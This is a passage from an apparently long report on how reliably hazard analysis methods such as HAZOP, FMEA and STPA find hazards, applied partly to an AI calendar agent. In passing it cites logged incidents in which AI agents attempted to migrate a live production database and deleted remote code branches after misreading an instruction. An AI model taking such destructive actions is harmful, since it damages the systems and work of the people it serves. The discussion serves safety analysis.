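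Even if the analysts had agreed fully, their lists would have been incomplete, because HAZOP missed more than a quarter of the hazards in accident reports (a validity of 71%).

The hospital teams also disagreed about causes and remedies. One team named 21 causes and the other 32, with 10 in common, which is 38% agreement on the measure in the table above. The shared causes were mostly general ones, such as lack of knowledge, lack of time and poor communication. The teams made 26 and 39 recommendations, with 9 in common, which is 28% agreement. The shared recommendations included training staff, introducing electronic prescribing and making the guidelines easier to find.

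In an FMEA, the recommendations are the closest thing to a list of rules. Shebl's counts show that the teams agreed even less on recommendations than on failures. Teams with different lists of failures could still have made the same recommendations, because a single measure can prevent several failures.

### Wording, scope and trivial entries

Some of the disagreement could be superficial. Teams may use different words for the same danger, draw the boundary of the system in different places, or differ only in which minor items they write down. Shebl's thesis includes both teams' complete lists, so readers can check these explanations.

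Differences in wording account for some of the gap. One team listed "not following a treatment protocol at all" and the other "not following a treatment protocol", but the table of common failures omits this pair and an almost identical pair about following the wrong protocol. Three looser matches are plausible, such as not finding anyone to take blood and a delay in taking it. With all five pairs added, the teams share 22 failures, agreement rises from 34% to 44%, and the estimated total falls from 147 to 114.

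Other matches in Shebl's table are generous. One pairs a team's failure to check the results of a bacterial culture with the other team's failure to send a sample for one, although these are different mistakes that call for different reminders. Shebl also matched a single failure on one list with two or three on the other when the other team had gone into more detail. Even with the five extra pairs, more than half of each list remains unmatched.

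Differences in scope explain little of the hospital result, because Shebl fixed where the process started and ended and which patients it covered. The abandoned enhancements did make the contractors' scopes differ, but excluding these enhancements raises agreement at the halfway point only from 51% to 56%.

The two lists differed on failures that the teams considered serious, as well as on trivial ones. Each hospital team scored every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for probability and for how hard it would be to detect. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, which FMEA teams use to decide what to fix first. The teams had no failure in common among the five that each ranked highest by this number. By Shebl's own matching, seven of these ten failures were not on the other team's list at all, about the same proportion as for the lists as a whole.

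The pattern is similar for severity scores alone. One team gave a 9 to missing instructions for monitoring the drug, and the other gave a 9 to doctors not checking on patients, especially at weekends. On the teams' scale, 8 means major injury and 10 means death. In Shebl's table, neither failure has a match on the other team's list.

The teams also scored the 17 shared failures very differently. The second team's risk priority numbers for them added up to 4,518 and the first team's to 1,165. Part of the gap comes from a general tendency to score high or low, but the teams also agreed only loosely on the order of the failures. The rank correlation was about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The gap in scores matters in practice because some hospitals act on every failure above a fixed score. With a threshold of 168, the first team would have had 3 failures to deal with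 and the second team 34. With a threshold of 200, the first team would have had none.

Shebl left out the detection score to test whether it caused the disagreement, and the teams' totals still differed significantly. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) reviewed the wider evidence in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* and advised against using FMEA to rank failures numerically, though mapping a process with people from several professions seemed valuable to them. Disagreement between teams does not show which of them is right. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) tested the validity of the two hospital analyses separately in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*.

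The defence contractors agreed more closely on severity. Of the 35 hazards on both logs at the end, they put 23 in the same severity category. Another 7 were one category apart and 3 were two apart. For the remaining 2, one contractor considered the hazard negligible and the other catastrophic. Caseley and colleagues found a reasonable explanation for most of the discrepancies. For example, one design used more toxic materials, which made the same hazard more dangerous. Still, only half of the 46 distinct hazards were on both logs and in the same severity category.

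### The evidence on STPA

There is very little evidence on the repeatability of STPA, the method that Doshi and colleagues adapted for AI agents. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes a trial in which 59 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission attended seminars and workshops on the method. In the workshops, random groups of two to eight people analysed two real systems from the nuclear industry. Both systems had design flaws that the original teams had missed and that had led to actual events. The participants did not know this, but every group found real flaws.

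All the groups worked on the same systems, so the organisers could have counted how many unsafe control actions any two groups had in common, but Thomas gives no such count. Thomas says only that teams of about four or more people produced "the most consistent results", and does not explain how anyone measured consistency. The groups could also ask an expert facilitator about the method throughout, which may have made their results more similar. A group's success in finding known flaws does not show how many other dangers it found or missed.

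In a section they wrote for the report, the commission's staff said they did not have a good understanding of what affects the quality of an STPA analysis. They wanted experience on a real project to learn how far the results depend on the analysts' competence.

Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, has since worked on making the method's last step, the search for scenarios that explain an unsafe control action, more uniform. Unsafe control actions already have a fixed form, with a controller, a type, a command and a context. For example, a car's computer gives the command to shift into park while the vehicle is moving. The search for scenarios had no comparable structure, and Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, quotes the complaint that it "feels ad-hoc". The listed advantages of the new formal procedure include greater repeatability, and another set of slides, *STPA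 Scenarios New Approach*, lists "less dependence on who is doing the analysis". If that is right, scenarios from the older procedure depended more on the analyst. The fixed form for unsafe control actions requires a context, but the analyst still has to think of one.

Another test is whether the same analyst gets similar results twice. When participants applied STPA on two separate occasions, it identified more risks than two other systems-based methods, but its stability and accuracy were only weak to moderate. The differences between the three methods were not statistically significant. This tests STPA directly, but it compares each analyst's results with their own earlier results and with a reference, not with other analysts' results.

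Researchers have measured agreement between analysts for STAMP-CAST, which applies the theory behind STPA to past accidents. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), safety practitioners analysed the 2018 collision in Arizona in which an automated Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian. The researchers gave them a control structure and 17 contributory factors, and asked them to decide which control or feedback link each factor belonged to and what type of failure it was.

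The researchers compared ten experienced participants with one another and found a median hit rate of 0.57, meaning that one analyst's decisions typically predicted a little over half of another's. They had set 0.8 as the acceptable level. All 30 participants repeated the analysis after four weeks, and their average hit rate against their own earlier work was 0.54. Participants therefore agreed with their own earlier work no better than the ten agreed with one another, although the groups are not strictly comparable. This suggests that the analysts disagreed partly because the individual decisions were hard, and not only because they had different backgrounds.

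The same article cites an earlier comparison of four independent analyses of a South Korean ferry disaster. The causal factors that analysts identified with STAMP-CAST overlapped by 65%. Both tests were easier than a hazard analysis in one respect, because the accident had already happened and investigators had described it. In the collision study, participants did not have to find the contributory factors. An analyst who applies STPA to a new AI agent has to draw the control structure and think of the dangers from scratch, so two such analysts would probably agree less.

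## Agreement between different methods

Two teams using the same method can each miss much of what the other finds. A second method might fill these gaps because it starts from different questions. But analyses by different methods usually also come from different people, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the people account for a difference between the lists.

### SWIFT and FMEA at one clinic

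On a single day, Potts and colleagues ran two workshops on the clinic for patients on blood thinners, one using SWIFT and the other using a healthcare version of FMEA. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer, and nobody took part in both. The same facilitators led both workshops, and both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, from obtaining the patient list to concluding the appointment, so neither could miss a hazard by leaving out a step that the other had included.

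The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group 72.

| List | Full match on the other list | Partial match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 17 | 11 | 33 | 61 |
| FMEA | 16 | 14 | 42 | 72 |

The rows differ because an entry on one list sometimes matches two on the other. For example, SWIFT's entry about a patient being unaware of an invitation matched two FMEA entries about different kinds of invitation.

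If a partial match counts as half, the FMEA group found 37% of SWIFT's risks and the SWIFT group found 32% of FMEA's. Agreement is 34%, the same as for the two London hospital teams that both used FMEA. The comparison is rough because the two studies matched entries in different ways, but it gives no reason to think that changing the method made more difference than changing the people. Potts and colleagues accept that the groups may have found different risks because they had different participants, but point out that structured methods are supposed to prevent this.

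The groups did not agree better on serious risks. The FMEA group rated each risk for likelihood and severity, and the 12 risks with the highest rating were analysed further. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, 5 had a partial match and 7 had no match. Those 7 include documenting an incorrect dose and failing to ensure that the patient understands a new dose. At the overall rate of matching, two or three of the 12 would have had a full match, so the lack of any could be due to chance.

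The SWIFT group chose three risks as the most important. Two were on the FMEA list but did not rank as high risks there. The third, a failure or delay in referring a patient to the service, had no good match on the FMEA list, although several narrower entries described similar problems.

Potts and colleagues use Chapman's formula to estimate that the clinic has 190 risks in total. Together, the two workshops found about 110 distinct risks, so both would have missed about 80. The estimated total rises to about 260 if partial matches count as no match, and falls to about 150 if they count as full matches. Different methods may also make different risks easy to find, which would raise the estimate.

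The estimate also leaves out hazards that neither group had a realistic chance of finding, and the clinic's earlier safety work suggests that some of these were important. Potts and colleagues compared the workshops with root cause analyses (investigations of what led to critical incidents), staff interviews, observation of the clinic and the minutes of its governance board. The comparison is narrative and gives no counts. The earlier work had identified communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem. Root cause analyses and interviews strongly indicated that the most serious risks arise when patients move between organisations, but this hardly came up in the workshops.

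They also mostly left out two topics that the board had spent time on: the choice and quality control of the machine that measures how fast blood clots, and the suitability of the rooms. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples. No one mentioned that the electronic record might disagree with the paper record patients carry.

Potts and colleagues attribute much of this to the diagram, which covered only what the clinic directly controlled. A diagram of successive tasks also has no obvious place for a room, a machine or a patient's understanding of the treatment. The FMEA group raised patients' understanding but set it aside because it did not fit the procedure. However, the group's list does include the entry about understanding a new dose.

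The workshops were small, and the participants had never used either method. The FMEA group had three times as long as the SWIFT group, though it spent some of that time scoring risks. Nine of the ten participants wanted more time, and a longer FMEA might have found more. The shared facilitators could also have carried ideas from the SWIFT session into the later FMEA session, but that would have made the lists more alike.

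### STPA against the older methods

One way to separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it is to have the same people use several methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, did this with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis (FTA), in which the analyst starts with a known accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Each group applied the three methods to three different systems (a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system). The pairings of method and system rotated between groups, so that each system was analysed once with each method.

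The students wrote software safety requirements, which are closer to rules than hazards are. On average, STPA produced 44% of the requirements reported for a system, FMEA 33% and FTA 23%. The differences were statistically significant, although they come from only nine sessions.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call these shares recall, but the unrounded figures (0.443, 0.326 and 0.231) add up to exactly 1. They would add up to more than 1 if two methods had produced the same requirement and it had been counted once in the total. Either no two lists shared a requirement, or duplicates were counted each time they appeared. The second explanation seems more likely, and in that case the shares only compare the lengths of the lists, so three identical lists would each score 33%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the STPA lists contained what the students found with FMEA.

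The researchers also sorted the requirements into types, such as missing input or wrong output. STPA covered 70% of the types on average, FMEA 63% and FTA 40%. Coverage of types is better evidence of breadth than the number of requirements, because repeating a requirement does not raise it. But the types came partly from a classification of control flaws in a book by Leveson, who developed STPA, which may have favoured STPA. STPA also took longer, averaging 116 minutes compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for FTA. It produced about a third more requirements than FMEA in about a quarter more time.

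Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) counted the overlap between the results of FMEA and STPA in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They analysed a system that uses radar and a camera to detect obstacles ahead of a car, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had applied STPA to it in an earlier study. A second researcher, who had not reviewed those results, applied FMEA using the same documents. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated that they spent about the same amount of time.

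STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, for a total of 30 distinct hazards. The paper's diagram shows 13 hazards found by both methods, 9 only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA, while its detailed table shows 11 found by both, 11 only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA. The counts differ because two STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so 11 STPA hazards correspond to 13 FMEA hazards. Agreement is about 56%, and Chapman's formula estimates a total of 35 to 41 hazards.

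The true overlap may be larger than the table shows. FMEA lists an erroneous radar and camera, and STPA lists a malfunction due to incorrect input from the object detection system, which consists mainly of the radar and camera. The table treats these as different hazards. It also matches STPA's missing signal to apply the brakes with FMEA's frequent restarts of the system, and lists no STPA match for FMEA's "activation of auto brake fails".

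Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods give similar results. They sorted the hazards by type to test the view that STPA finds more hazards involving software, human error and interactions between components. The methods found about the same number of software hazards, and neither found a human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system. STPA described causes in more detail, especially messages that arrive late or not at all.

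This comparison used only one analyst per method, so it cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The STPA analyst had at most five years' experience, and the FMEA analyst had twenty years in industry. STPA could be the better method and still have produced similar results because its analyst was less experienced.

### The claim that STPA finds more

Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim in their STPA handbook. They write that in all the evaluations comparing STPA with traditional methods, STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found and many more, often involving software or situations in which nothing had failed. They add that in some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing, and only STPA found its cause.

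In several published comparisons, STPA found things that other methods or official documents had left out. Sulaman and colleagues describe one on a Japanese unmanned cargo spacecraft, where STPA identified all the causes in the fault tree analysis used for certification, plus others in software, system design and integration. In another, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, STPA led to 19 safety requirements that were in neither of two official documents. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a third, on an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which STPA identified hazards that the aerospace industry's recommended process omitted.

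Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who created or helped develop STPA ran the earlier comparisons. A method's developers are probably among its most skilled users, and they have an interest in its success, so others may not get the same results. This does not make the results wrong, and the 19 requirements are useful whoever found them.

The order of the analyses also matters. The official analysis of the altitude procedure dates from 2008 and the STPA comparison from 2012. Analysts who can read an earlier list can easily include everything on it, and anything they add counts in favour of the newer method. A fair test would keep each team from seeing the other's results, then compare the two lists to find what each had missed. It would still not reveal hazards that both teams had missed.

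In the comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, eight of the 21 hazards that FMEA found had no counterpart on the STPA list. Matching the two lists better would reduce that number, but probably not to zero, because the eight include poor operating system performance and an attacker posing as a measurement device.

A defender of STPA could reply that the handbook's claim is about causal scenarios, and that Sulaman and colleagues found STPA's causes more detailed. They could also reply that a more experienced analyst might have thought of the attacker. That may well be true, but it makes completeness depend on the analyst, and adopting STPA for an AI agent does not give a developer an analyst as experienced as Leveson or Thomas.

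### A blind test on a nuclear plant system

The best answer to these objections would be a test in which the analysts don't know about an accident that has already happened. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) sponsored such a test on high-pressure coolant injection, a system that pumps water into a nuclear reactor. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describe it as a blind study to see which of multiple methods could identify the accident.

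EPRI compared methods because utility engineers found traditional failure analysis less effective than they would like for digital equipment, according to its project manager, Ray Torok, in the transcript of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). He also noted that even software without faults can cause problems, for example if the requirements contain an error.

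*Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) appears to present the same test. A steam turbine drives the pump, and a controller regulates the turbine's speed by adjusting a governor valve. The plant's operating history included a problem with the turbine in which no component had failed. The STPA analysis found that a command to open the valve further would be unsafe when the turbine was already running too fast.

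The analysis also listed reasons why the controller might give this command. A misaligned switch might be slow to register that the steam valve has opened, so the signal enabling the controller arrives too late. The valve might also open too slowly, or a sensor might report the wrong flow. FMEA can include misaligned switches and faulty sensors too, but an analyst who asks only how each part can fail might not consider a command that is correct at one turbine speed and dangerous at another.

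Thomas reports that STPA identified the problem, but gives no results for the other methods and no count of what STPA missed. The slide lists 14 possible causes under this command. A longer analysis is more likely to contain any given accident, so a full comparison would need the length of each method's list. It would also need the rule for deciding that an entry matched. A test with one accident can only give a validity of 0% or 100%. This accident involved no component failure, and STPA's developers designed it to find accidents of that kind. An accident caused by a worn part would have been a fairer test of FMEA.

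The project was also not wholly independent of STPA's developers, since the 2013 transcript lists Thomas with EPRI's team. But the blind design protects against one important bias, because analysts who do not know about an accident cannot work backwards from it. Together, the project and the NRC workshops described in the previous section are good evidence that STPA can find problems the original engineers overlooked.

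EPRI compared the strengths of six approaches, and its presenters told the NRC that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several. The four main ones were event trees, two kinds of FMEA, and STPA. EPRI's later procedure for digital systems relies on STPA to determine hazards and their causes, and Gibson (2022), in *Risk Informed Design*, calls STPA "efficient and proven" based on several EPRI workshops and experiments. The procedure still combines STPA with fault trees.

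### What each method tends to find

These comparisons are too small to rank the methods, but many of the hazards that only one method found are the kind that method is suited to finding.

FMEA tends to find parts and steps that fail, including parts that give no commands. The diagram of the car's collision system has no box for an operating system or a security boundary. The FMEA analyst added both when dividing the system into components, and so found the slow software and the false measurement device. An STPA analyst working through the commands in the diagram has no particular reason to consider either. FMEA also involves a lot of unnecessary work. Torok warned that analysts who start from components examine many effects that don't matter for safety, and suggested that starting from the losses might cut a thousand-page FMEA to a hundred pages.

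STPA tends to find commands that the system carries out correctly at the wrong moment. Three of the 11 hazards that only STPA found in the car involve unnecessary automatic braking. The FMEA analyst asked how each function could fail, and listed brakes that do not come on. The turbine valve and the calendar agent's email about a medical appointment are similar cases.

FTA is suited to finding combinations of events that lead to a known danger, which FMEA does poorly. It is less suited to discovering a danger that nobody has named. For the calendar agent, a fault tree could show how a private title reaches Bob, but only if someone had already listed that leak as a danger.

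HAZOP tends to find departures from the intended flow or operation, and it seems to do this well within its own search pattern, based on Suokas's coverage figure of 89%. It is less clear what SWIFT tends to find. At the clinic, the SWIFT group found twice as many risks as the FMEA group in the first step, obtaining the patient list (16 against 8), but fewer than half as many in the last (5 against 12). Each method had only one workshop, so this pattern could be due to time or to who attended.

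The system description that an analysis starts from can matter more than the choice of method. Sulaman and colleagues cite an experiment that compared FMEA with misuse cases, which software developers first used for security requirements. When the system's requirements were written as use cases, misuse cases were better at finding failures in users' interactions with the system, and FMEA was better at finding failures in its inner workings. An agent can fail in both ways, so a developer who describes only its tools will probably list too few of the failures that arise from what users ask for and how they read the answers.

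Adding another method helps least with anything outside the description that all the methods share. At the clinic, that description left out handovers to other health services. For the calendar agent, it would leave out what happens to an email after it is sent. For example, Bob's own AI assistant might read the notice and cancel his train, but an analysis confined to the agent's three tools would not include Bob's assistant.

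## Hazards that only later incidents revealed

Comparing lists cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from all of them, but an incident may. The most direct test would be to record a list, run the system for years and then check every incident against the list. Taylor did something similar in 1981, studying the completeness of a risk analysis procedure while engineers built and then operated a chemical plant. Most of the available figures come from easier tests, in which researchers start from past incidents and check whether an analysis had listed them or would have.

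### Two hospital lists and 22 incidents

The two London hospital teams carried out their FMEAs of vancomycin and gentamicin in 2009. Shebl and colleagues then searched the hospitals' incident database for the three years up to January 2009 and found 52 reports about the two antibiotics. They excluded reports outside the scope of the analyses, such as those involving children or dialysis patients, which left 22.

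Of these 22 incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were missed doses and two involved a drug chart that gave the wrong route for the medication. Missed doses were the most common type of incident in the database, but neither team had listed them.

The incidents came before the analyses, which means the teams left out something that had already happened several times in their own hospitals. Past events should be easier to list than future ones, so 59% is probably too high as an estimate of how well the lists would predict later incidents. The order of events does remove one bias, because the hospitals could not yet have used the lists to prevent any incidents.

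The percentage is imprecise and depends heavily on one omission. Even if the 22 incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 77%. Seven of the nine missed incidents involved the same hazard, a nurse not giving the dose. If anyone on either team had suggested it, the score would have been 20 out of 22, or 91%.

The process map probably doesn't explain that missing line. At the blood-thinner clinic, handovers to other health services were missing partly because the diagram covered only what the clinic controlled. In the hospitals, one of the researchers followed pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories and drew a separate flowchart. Its main steps, which included giving the drug, matched those of both teams. In FMEA, a team lists the ways each step can fail, and the simplest failure at this step is that nobody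 gives the drug.

The researchers also asked for comments on the results from 56 staff who had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One questioned the scoring scales and one was content. The third named important failures that the teams had overlooked. Like the missed doses, these were omissions, such as not checking for allergies or not recording the patient's weight and age.

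Incident databases are a poor sample of what goes wrong, as Shebl and colleagues acknowledge. They cite one comparison in which reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the adverse events found by a systematic review of patient records, and another in which spontaneous reports caught 1% of prescribing errors. A missed dose may be easier to notice than a doctor's poor decision. If so, missed doses are overrepresented in the database, and the lists covered more than 59% of the real errors. The lists could also have covered less than that, if the errors that nobody reports are also the ones that nobody thinks of. Either way, the lists should have included missed doses, because seven reports are enough to establish that they happen.

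Under-reporting also makes it hard to check the teams' frequency estimates against the database. The teams expected most of their failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams may have exaggerated, but a monthly error would appear in the database only about once every eight years if staff reported it 1% of the time.

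A more generous auditor could have counted missed doses under one team's entry, "not following a treatment protocol at all", which would have raised the score. But that entry gives the hospital no reason to check that nurses give each dose.

### Sixty-nine incidents in process plants

Suokas and Pyy covered more methods and more incidents, but without running any analysis. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank called FACTS, then judged which of the factors behind these incidents the methods would have identified if applied to the whole plant. The four methods were HAZOP; FMEA; action error analysis, which examines what happens when operators make mistakes; and the management oversight and risk tree, which works through a large diagram of possible failings in an organisation.

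| Where the contributing factor lay | Validity |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 0.66 |
| Human actions | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |
| All factors | 0.55 |

The most difficult factors to identify were maintenance errors, misdiagnosis of the state of the process, and design errors.

The total of 0.55 depends on the mix of factors. If it is a simple average over all of them, physical factors made up between a third and two-thirds of the factors, and the total would have been lower for a system with less equipment. Figures from 1980s chemical plants can't be used to calculate a number for an AI agent. But the methods worked best on physical equipment, which has almost no equivalent in the calendar agent, whose leak concerns who is allowed to know what.

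Even the 0.33 for management and information needs a qualification, because Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover such factors mainly in general terms and less often in the specific form they took in an incident. Entries for physical hazards can also be too general. According to an article from AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, many hazard studies stop at "potential overpressurization". A vessel at 1.3 times its maximum allowable pressure may survive with some damage, while one at 3.5 times almost certainly fails catastrophically. A test of validity would count the general entry as a hit, but an engineer could not tell from it which safeguard to install.

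The 0.55 could be too high because the evaluators knew how each incident had unfolded, and hindsight makes it easy to believe that a guide word would have led a team to the cause. Real teams also get tired, and Pasman and Rogers note in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks* that a team that has brainstormed all morning gets much less done in the afternoon.

The figure could also be too low. A real team includes people who know things about the plant that are not in any drawing, and an evaluator who considers only the method's procedure may not account for that knowledge. If some of the plants had already fixed the hazards that earlier studies found, the remaining incidents would have been harder to foresee. Suokas's earlier dissertation, which compared actual HAZOP studies with accidents, reported a higher figure, 71%, although for different systems.

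The 0.55 refers to contributing factors, not whole incidents. Suppose an accident has three contributing factors, and analysts have an independent 0.55 probability of finding each one. They would find all three in only 17% of such accidents, but at least one in 91%. The list therefore protects people much better than 0.55 suggests if removing any one factor would have prevented the accident, but much less well if engineers need to foresee the whole sequence to recognise the danger. Independence is unlikely in practice, because analysts who overlook one management failing will probably overlook related ones.

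### How well the claim of one half holds up

Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) make a broader claim in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards we need to know*. They write that in studies of whether analysts had predicted an incident's scenario, figures of "only half of the important scenarios identified are common". Their abstract doesn't name these studies. The Finnish 55% and the hospital 59% would fit that description, and Suokas's 71% would fit it less well. The claim may rest partly on the same Finnish work, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

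Other sources make the same point without giving a number. Pasman and Rogers call scenario identification an "Achilles heel" of risk assessment and write that many accidents followed scenarios nobody had thought of in the early analysis. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion from investigations of industrial incidents and criticises companies for treating hazard reviews as a formality.

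"About half" is a fair rough summary of a few small tests, though "half to three-quarters" would be safer. Both are far below the 95% that The Chemical Engineer's *How to Assess Hazards* assumes for the sake of argument when it explains why companies should repeat their studies. An analysis that finds 55% to 71% of hazards misses six to nine times as many as one that finds 95%.

The evidence from a larger set of accidents is less clear. *Multi-level Failure, Causality and Hazard Insights via Knowledge Based Systems* (Németh and Cameron, 2018) summarises a study by Jarvis and Goddard of 100 industrial losses between 1996 and 2015, each of more than $50 million. According to the summary, inadequate hazard analysis was the main management failing in 7% of the losses that began with a mechanical failure, and hazard analysis was associated with 28% of the other losses and 48% of all losses. These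 percentages can't all measure the same thing, because the share for all losses can't be higher than the shares for both groups. The 48% may include every loss in which hazard analysis played some role.

Jarvis and Goddard also used "hazard analysis" to include deciding how many layers of protection a hazard needs and how reliable they have to be. A loss could therefore count against the analysis even if the team had listed the hazard but chosen too weak a safeguard.

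The AIChE article says an incident can mean either that the team did not identify the hazard, or that a safeguard failed or was never really a safeguard. In terms of validity, only the first is a failure of the analysis. If the hazard was on the list, the analysis succeeded, however badly the hazard was controlled. A leak through the calendar agent's meeting descriptions would therefore count as a success for the analysis, since the hazard was listed and only the rule was too narrow.

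### The kinds of hazard that analysts miss

Omissions, such as a missed dose or an unchecked allergy, are one of several kinds of hazard that recur in these tests and in the wider literature. A guardrail that inspects tool calls has trouble catching omissions, because an agent that forgets to tell Bob about a new meeting time makes no call to inspect. The mustlist of Doshi and colleagues can catch this omission, but only because the analyst had already listed late notice of a change as a loss.

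Analysts also tend to miss what happens outside normal operation. Maintenance errors were among the most difficult factors for the methods in the Finnish study, and Pasman and Rogers write that accidents often occur during start-ups, shutdowns and major overhauls, when more can go wrong and operators have less control. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure. For the calendar agent, the equivalent of a first filling might be when the user connects a second calendar or a developer changes what `list_events` returns. One incident in Anthropic's log, in which an agent tried to migrate a live production database, also arose from a maintenance task.

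In a misdiagnosis, someone acts sensibly on a mistaken picture of the situation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems and took the wrong actions. Slovic and colleagues attributed this to inadequate training and the design of the control room. An agent in Anthropic's log made a similar mistake when it misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches. A rule against such mistakes is hard to write because the same action would have been right if the agent's reading had been correct.

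Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, attributes such gaps to the methods themselves. In her view, tools such as HAZOP and fault trees rely on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete, particularly now that systems depend heavily on computers and people's roles have changed. Leveson created STPA, so she has an interest in this explanation, but it fits misdiagnosis well. It does not explain the missed doses, which any of the older methods could have found.

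Hazard analyses also repeatedly miss organisational failings. In the Finnish study, validity was lowest for these failings, and Pasman and Rogers report that HAZOP's weakness on human error and organisational failure became clear early. The clinic's handovers are another example, since no single organisation controlled them.

Analysts may also think of a hazard and then dismiss it. According to the AIChE article, teams often set aside a severe scenario as "double jeopardy", meaning that several independent failures would have to happen at once. But the failures may not be independent. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core because their electrical cables were not kept apart. A team that multiplied the five systems' small failure probabilities would have considered this practically impossible.

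Safeguards can create hazards. A relief valve that protects a vessel from bursting may release hot, flammable gas where people work, and the AIChE article recommends analysing the place of discharge as a separate scenario. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. Slovic and colleagues cite research that found higher average yearly losses after the dams were built than before. Permission prompts may have a similar effect on users of AI agents, who feel protected by the prompts but have stopped reading them.

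These categories come from both tests and examples. Slovic and colleagues chose accidents that illustrate how experts go wrong, so their examples do not show how often each kind of miss occurs.

### Studies that leave out start-up and maintenance

Some practitioners blame the way companies use HAZOP rather than the method itself. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute, which has led many thousands of these studies, maintains that a good one finds nearly all major accident scenarios. Such a study needs a competent leader, an expert team and reasonably up-to-date drawings, and it has to cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance on the running plant as well as normal operation. When HAZOPs miss something, the consultancy writes, it is usually because the client did not agree to analyse these other modes. By its figures, 70% to 80% of major accidents happen during non-routine operation,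 which more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited fail to cover.

The consultancy also had pairs of equally expert teams analyse the same unit at several sites. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed only 5% of the major scenarios that the other found. If the teams were independent and all major scenarios were equally easy to find, both teams would have missed only about one major scenario in 400. That is far better than the hospital teams did. But the consultancy gives these figures without the data behind them, and it has a commercial interest in the method.

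The consultancy is probably right that many hazards are missed because work is skipped, and Pasman and Rogers also recommend spending more of the experts' time on non-routine activities. The figures would imply that most HAZOPs do worse than the tests above suggest. A study that found every hazard of normal operation and nothing else would cover only 20% to 30% of major accidents, unless many of the hazards behind the other accidents also arise in normal operation. It makes little difference to anyone relying on an existing hazard list whether the method failed or the client cut the study short.

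However, this does not explain the hospital result, because giving a patient a dose is among the most routine tasks in a hospital. It only partly explains the Finnish result, because Suokas and Pyy assumed that someone had applied the methods to the whole plant, and maintenance errors were still among the hardest factors to identify.

The conditions also make the consultancy's claim difficult to test. If a team overlooks a dangerous chemical reaction, the consultancy blames poor management of the site's safety information rather than HAZOP. In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) likewise holds the leader mainly responsible for the quality of a study and adds that problems in the organisation can compromise it. Both may be right about the causes, but a method that is complete only when the people and organisation using it are good enough cannot by itself guarantee that a list is complete.

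### Why people do not notice a missing branch

Part of the explanation is how people recall dangers. Slovic and colleagues describe the availability heuristic, in which people judge an event likely if examples come to mind easily. They cite research on residents of flood plains, who seemed to think that no flood could do more damage than those they had recently experienced. When Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans die of various causes, people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from undramatic ones that kill one person at a time and are common in non-fatal form. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which actually killed about 11 times as many.

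The hospital teams relied on their own experience and knowledge to think of potential failures, so their lists probably depended heavily on what came to mind easily. Missed doses are common and usually undramatic, and each one affects a single patient. They may have seemed so ordinary that nobody considered them failures worth recording, although Shebl's data cannot confirm this.

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people who look over a finished list notice what is missing. They used a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some participants saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The instructions warned all participants that the named branches probably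 did not cover every possibility. Participants then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

The researchers tested college students and later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table gives the mean estimates, in per cent.

| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, shortened tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, shortened tree |
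|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | 41 | 48 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | 10 | 23 |
| Engine | 8 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Starting system | 20 | not shown | 11 | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14 | not shown | 25 | not shown |
| Mischief | 5 | not shown | 3 | not shown |
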